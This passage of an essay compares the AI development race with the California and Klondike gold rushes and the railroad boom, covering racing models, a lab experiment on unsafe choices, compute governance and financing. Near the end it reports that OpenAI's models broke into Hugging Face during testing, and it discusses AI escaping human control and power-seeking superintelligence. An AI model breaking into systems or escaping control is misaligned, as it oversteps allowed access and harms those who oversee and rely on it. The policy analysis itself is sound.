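The labs go too fast for two reasons. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake, but each lab counts only its own loss when deciding how fast to go. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The labs also compete for a commercial prize that an early finisher is more likely to win. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of the prize, compared with one in three if all three are level.

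Gan measures haste by the reduction in risk a lab would require to wait another month. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the labs would wait if doing so cut the total of the monthly risks by 0.25 percentage points, which reflects the ordinary preference for getting money sooner. Racing labs would require a cut of about 8.3 points. Ignoring the other labs' losses accounts for 0.5 points of the difference, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points.

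| Situation in Gan's main scenario | Compute spent on capability | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

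A lab that slows down alone achieves far less than a common rule does. If it adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce the share of compute they devote to capability only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from Dziuda and her co-authors, in which rivals respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. The rivals in Gan's model also slow down when the restraint is large, but not enough to replace a common rule.

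Gan's most unexpected result is that open source would end the race. If every lab published its capability findings at once, each lab's research would advance all the others, so none could get ahead. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them to.

They would slow down because discovery would no longer give anyone an advantage, a problem that patents exist to prevent. Companies therefore have a strong reason not to publish, unlike George Carmack, who could tell other miners about his gold because he had already claimed his share. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that labs keep some research private and that foreign rivals would read whatever they published. His model also covers only the danger of an AI escaping its makers' control, not what criminals might do with published methods.

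Gan finds that the White House accord would not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. Better safety research would still reduce the danger, but the labs would use some of the improvement to go faster. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept to the same speed, but only to 66 per cent once they sped up.

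### How much Gan's numbers can support

The 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs use half their compute for capability, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this fast, but it cannot show that competition makes them do so.

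The 69-month figure is a result, but it depends on the same inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule cuts it to about 4 per cent, and the contest explains less than half of the difference on average, compared with about two-thirds in the main scenario. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the labs do not choose the assumed speed, however strong the contest is. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, though those figures do not assume a rapid takeoff.

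The common rule also requires labs to nearly stop capability work. They would spend 0.06 per cent of their compute on it for almost six years, while their total compute doubled every six months and grew nearly 2,900-fold. It is hard to see who would pay for those chips while the models barely improved, and Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs. The rule that adds at most a year is more realistic, but it still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

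The finding about the accord depends less on these numbers, but it assumes that audits can affect only safety work. An unfavorable audit could also lead a board to delay an AI system, and the model cannot represent that.

### An experiment with 338 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and told them to imagine running rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

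In each round, each player chose either a Safe move, which took them forward one step, or an Unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A player's risk of a setback was the share of their moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a player who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent risk.

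Before collecting the data, the researchers registered two main predictions: people would play Safe more often when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their attitudes to risk would affect how often they played Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced.

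The design may explain why the higher maximum made no difference. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who does the same expects 59 points. Playing Unsafe once wins the race and raises the expected score to about 103 points when the maximum is 60 per cent, or 99 when it is 90 per cent. A player who wanted only to get slightly ahead therefore had almost the same reason to take a risk in both versions.

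The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing the early results. Participants in it chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, which suggests that risk does matter when it is low enough. But this version ran later than the others and with a different mix of people. About 69 per cent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 per cent when the maximum was 60 per cent and 43 per cent when it was 90 per cent. The effect is no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality and other differences.

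After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival did. In the fullest version of the analysis, if a player who had just played Safe had a 50 per cent chance of playing Unsafe next, a rival's Unsafe move would raise that chance to about 65 per cent. The pattern is strong in the main analysis but narrowly misses the usual standard of significance in another model that the researchers had planned in advance.

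The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just played Safe, but this result is barely significant and disappears if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice. In a simpler analysis that ignores interactions between the players' moves and positions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

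*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares language models with the human players, reproduced four of the main estimates almost exactly from the same data, so a calculation error is unlikely. Testing whether the patterns are real would require new participants, because searching one dataset tends to turn up some patterns that are due to chance.

### Would companies behave the same way?

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less careful. Showing that would require a comparison with people who developed the same technology alone, or with no prize for finishing first. The researchers also did not control who fell behind or whose rival played Unsafe. Both resulted from the players' earlier choices, so the patterns may not be cause and effect.

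The participants also risked only their own money. No move could hurt a bystander, and players lost nothing when a rival had a setback. The experiment therefore leaves out the harm to other people that makes haste in AI most dangerous. Companies might be more reckless than these players, because others would bear much of the damage. Or they might be more careful, because they have more than £2 at stake and answer to courts, customers and staff who can resign.

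The AI industry does have a counterpart to copying a rival's carelessness. OpenAI's rules let it lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, and Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause. These documents are better evidence about companies than the experiment is, because the companies wrote them. But a company with such a rule might not use it, and both companies later held models back.

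Anthropic's pause in November partly tests the models. If Dziuda and her co-authors are right about credible commitments, OpenAI and Google should release their own models more slowly. Gan's model predicts a smaller response, and perhaps none if the pause has slowed Anthropic only slightly. Release dates will be easy to observe, but rivals may also use the pause to win customers while training their next models at full speed.

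## Where the comparison between gold and AI fails

AI differs from gold in ways that affect how careful developers are likely to be. Some differences should encourage care, since frontier developers are few and depend on huge data centres that a government can find. But people can copy a model endlessly, the worst accident could be far larger than anything a miner caused, and states have joined the race.

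### Gold runs out, but people can copy a model

When a miner dug up an ounce of gold, nobody else could have it. An AI model is a file that any number of people can copy and run without using it up. Researchers can also improve on a rival's methods once they learn them. A developer that waits can therefore still build its model, which should make care somewhat more likely, unless the first developer to finish keeps the whole market for good.

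Copying also makes safety work easier, because once one company discovers a method, the others can adopt it with very little effort. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that countries might collaborate on safety research even if they can agree on nothing else.

Some mistakes with AI are impossible to undo. A hydraulic mining company stopped adding gravel to the river when it shut off its hose, and a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

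A single incautious developer can also cancel out the caution of all the others, a problem that Rendall and his co-authors call the "unilateralist's curse". If ten developers have each built a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging its model as safe, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them publishes. By contrast, if the owners of nine out of ten equal gold mines on a river had kept their gravel out of the water, the river would have received only a tenth as much.

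### A few rich developers

California's farmers could not sue effectively while thousands of separate miners were dumping gravel. AI development is more concentrated, and the White House needed only six signatures for its AI accord. Regulators know whom to inspect, and injured people will often know whom to sue.

Rich companies also have more to lose in court. A $1,000 precaution that removes a 10 per cent chance of doing $50,000 of damage is well worth taking, because it prevents $5,000 of damage on average. But a miner who owned only $500 could lose no more than that, so his expected loss from a lawsuit would be $50 and he would skip the precaution. A company that could pay the full $50,000 would take it. This stronger incentive to take care disappears once an accident costs more than the company is worth, and even Anthropic could not pay for several trillion dollars of damage.

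Wealth also buys political influence. In Thompson's *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself* (2025), the historian Richard White describes how the men who ran the western railroads created modern political lobbying and, by and large, bought Congress. So although a few rich AI companies may be easier to regulate than a crowd of miners, they may also be better at preventing regulation.

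In *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) wrote that the race to build AI apps "is not the same as the California gold rush". But they worried that the prospect of outsized profits could distort people's values in a similar way. They compared the miners' claims on public land with AI companies' use of copyrighted work to train models before courts had decided whether that was legal. In both cases, people got rich partly by moving faster than the law. Sanders and Schneier also pointed to Kenyan workers who earned little more than a dollar an hour reviewing violent and abusive material for OpenAI.

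These examples are good evidence that AI companies push against rules and leave others to bear some of the harm. They are weaker evidence about accidents, since a company can be aggressive about copyright and still be careful about biological weapons. The essay is also partly out of date. It compared American AI to the Wild West because Congress had not acted, but California's law and the EU's AI Act now cover the leading developers.

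### Harm on a larger scale

Mining debris ruined farms along a few rivers, but Rendall and his co-authors argue that superintelligence could endanger everyone if it escaped human control. Even without being hostile, it could harm people by using resources they need. Rendall's team cites a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. AI that seeks power might not get it, so the survey result is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

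AI developers would be among the victims, which gives them a reason for care that the hydraulic companies lacked. But the economic models of racing suggest this reason may not be enough, because a company that stops alone is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes.

Lawsuits eventually worked in California, but the scale of the danger from AI also rules them out. The farmers could keep suing until they won because the early damage was small enough to survive and plain enough to prove in court. After a worldwide catastrophe, there might be nobody left to sue. Any limit would have to come before the harm, as it did when Congress made hydraulic miners get permits. But companies can still dismiss the danger as speculation at that point, so the larger stakes don't make them much more likely to take care, even though care is much more valuable.

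### AI can speed up its own development

Miners could use gold to find more gold only by spending it on better equipment. AI models already do much of the programming for their successors, so progress could keep accelerating.

The faster AI progresses, the more a developer loses by delaying. If AI capability doubled once a year, a developer six months ahead of its rival would have a model about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubled every month, the same lead would make its model 64 times as capable as the rival's, and the developer would give up far more by spending six months on tests. AI could speed up safety research too, but only if companies use it for that and can trust the results. On balance, this difference makes care less likely, and it could outweigh the other differences if progress became fast enough.

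### States in the race

In 1898 Canada sent police to the mountain passes partly to get there before the United States, but neither government was trying to find gold itself. Governments do want AI for themselves, for military as well as economic power. Rendall and his co-authors see three dangers in a race between the United States and China: the other side might win, fear of losing might start a war, and people might lose control of AI. They quote a warning that officials could come to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed worse.

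A Californian court could order a mine to stop work, but no court can reliably stop a powerful state from developing AI. Rivalry between states also weakens domestic rules, because companies and politicians can argue that any restriction helps China.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of AI is a reason to race, because if the United States built up a healthy lead, it could use some of it to work on safety. This agrees with the models of claiming races, in which a clear leader has time to wait. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan works only if China does not attack first and the American government wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration wants to.

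They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They find no clear public signs of that goal and none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and they note that much of the American lobbying about a race comes from the technology industry. The United States has itself let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Public behaviour cannot rule out a secret programme. Even if China isn't racing, the belief that it is could push both countries into a real race, so rivalry between states makes care less likely either way.

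### Could compute serve as the mountain passes did?

The Klondike police could inspect almost everyone because few routes crossed the mountains. Frontier AI developers all need compute, and large amounts of it are hard to hide. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a typical 200-megawatt training campus costs $8.2 billion and uses as much electricity as 170,000 American households. Such a campus needs its own substations and high-voltage connections. Governments can also monitor the chips before they reach a data centre, since a large share of the most advanced ones come from Taiwan.

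Some chips get past the checks. The Asia Society, which favours tighter American export controls, cites the $2.5 billion indictment over equipment made by Supermicro, an American server maker. It concludes that people can defeat paper declarations by relabelling shipments in a rented warehouse. The proposed Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry security features, which could include regular checks of their location. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted the chips, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Location checks would not show what a chip's owner was using it for.

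Developers could also spread a training run over many clusters, each too small for regulators to notice. To prevent this, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends that owners register any cluster above a set level of processing speed or memory.

Better training methods are a more serious problem, because they reduce the compute a developer needs. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies those rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, the threshold for California's law. It assumes training runs for a year on Nvidia H100 chips.

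| Time from now | Chips needed if compute falls threefold a year | Chips needed if it falls sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| One year | 2,700 | 130 |
| Two years | 890 | 2 |
| Three years | 300 | Less than 1 |

One chip could do the job after about eight years at the slower rate, or just over two at the faster rate, though nobody knows whether progress that fast could last. Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but they would then have to inspect more and more ordinary computing. The police on the Chilkoot Pass did not have this problem, because the terrain did not change.

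Some people can avoid the checkpoint by starting from a model that someone else has trained. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, or further training an existing model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. A small model can also do better if it uses more compute when answering. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that criminals may therefore turn to open-weight models instead of trying to trick a company's guarded one. Some of these models run on consumer hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Qwen3.5, a Chinese model family whose smaller versions came with instructions for running them locally.

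Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that AI has outgrown a policy centred on hardware. That goes too far for the most capable models, because better methods also help the companies with the most chips, so new abilities will probably still appear first in large data centres. Rules on compute could delay those abilities and require tests before anyone develops them further, but they cannot stop other people from reproducing them later. The delay would be useful if people used it to repair vulnerable software, for example, but it would help much less against a danger that has no defence.

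### The railroads as a rival comparison

The gold rushes are a poor guide to how AI is financed. Most forty-niners could start digging with a few tools, whereas AI companies have to spend enormous sums before most of the revenue arrives. The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026) prefers to compare AI with the American railroad boom of the 1870s. In *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, he writes that the railroad network doubled between 1865 and 1872, to 70,000 miles. Spending on railroad construction averaged about 2.5 per cent of GDP through the 1870s and 1880s. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that spending on AI will average 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032.

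More than three-quarters of the railroad money came from bonds. The banker Jay Cooke promised to raise $100 million for a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast, but by early 1873 he had raised only $14 million. He began putting his own bank's deposits into the project, and on 18 September the bank closed. Within two years, a third of American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest, and companies had almost stopped building new lines.

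The large technology companies at first paid for AI mostly from their profits. In November 2025 Thompson still described this as a difference from the railroads, though he noted that borrowing was rising fast. By September 2026 Van Nieuwerburgh expected investment by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their combined operating cash flow that year for the first time. Ahamed explains that each company may know the industry is building too much and still keep building, because the rewards for a winner look so large.

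The railroad comparison also allows for a boom that ruins its investors but leaves something useful behind. Reviewing Ahamed's book in *The year the bubble burst*, Edwards (2026) observes that most of the railways from that period are still in use, and he expects the data centres to outlast a crash too. The computing equipment inside them may not, because it becomes obsolete much faster than a railway line, and it accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of a training campus.

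AI also has more paying customers than many earlier booms had at this stage. In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, Warren and Gildea (2026) estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. But revenue would have to grow by 64 per cent a year to cover the cost of those that companies have committed to build over the next two years.

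For safety, the railroads best show how debt affects a company's incentives. White says the railroad promoters realised that debt could make them rich as long as somebody else was responsible for it. People who keep the winnings from a gamble and leave others with the losses have a reason to take more risks. A crash could slow the AI race, as one set back the railroad network by about five years, but a company short of cash might also cut its safety staff. Congress was no quicker to regulate railroads than mines, and did not require power brakes and automatic couplers on trains until 1893, the same year it required permits for hydraulic mining.

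Gold rushes are still a better comparison than the western railroads for people rushing into a field before there are rules. The railroads had government loans and land grants from the beginning, while the forty-niners arrived before any law allowed them to dig.

### Will institutions slow AI down?

A miner could spend his gold dust as soon as he had washed it, but a hospital that buys an AI model has to test it, train staff and change its procedures before patients benefit. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on this kind of human and organisational change than on the models' growing abilities. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Two of them had compared it to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment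 Institute in 2025.

Kapoor and his co-authors use medicine as their main example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. They want to reform institutions so that trials can be quicker and still serve their purpose. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and with people who want to keep every existing procedure.

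Reaching a new capability a few months early may be worth less than AI companies assume. Cautious customers could also make up for some of the care that developers skip. Gold buyers never had to ask how a miner had treated the river, but a hospital that refuses to use an untested model gives its developer a good reason to test it.

But some dangers don't depend on customers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any customer could have refused to buy them, and a criminal can use an open-weight model without an institution's approval. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put much of their hope in society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents. But even improved defences against AI could fail, as Marysville's levees did, if attacks improve faster.

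Their view would also need revising if AI took over most AI research. In their first tests, which they plan to repeat often, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Frequent testing is sensible because Anthropic expects its future models to speed up research dramatically.

### What two famous rushes can establish

We cannot infer from California and the Klondike how often gold rushes cause serious harm, because people remember these two partly for how dramatic they were. Suppose there had been 100 rushes, and ten badly harmed outsiders. If half of those ten became famous, but only one in twenty of the others did, history books would cover five of the harmful rushes and four or five of the others. A reader would conclude that about half of all rushes do serious harm, rather than one in ten. The bias could also run the other way, since a rush that killed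 people in a remote place may have left few records.

The two rushes also differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate any one cause. They were not independent, because Canada borrowed parts of its mining law from California. The railroad boom is not a separate case either. Edwards mentions that Californian gold helped pay for it, and White says the government backed the first transcontinental line to keep California in the Union.

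Two cases can disprove a general rule. The Klondike shows that a rush does not always make a town lawless, and California shows that people can know about serious damage for decades before a court stops it. Cases can also suggest explanations for researchers to test elsewhere, such as the idea that people take fewer precautions when they would lose their place by pausing.

Estimating the odds takes a much larger sample. Gildea examined nearly 800 technologies from the past three centuries and found about 200 booms that required physical construction. About three-quarters ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak. These figures are a better guide to an AI investor's risks than the story of Jay Cooke, but they do not measure harm to anyone else. A similar study of safety would have to record when each boom first hurt outsiders, when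 the people responsible learned of the harm, and how long it took for anyone to stop them.
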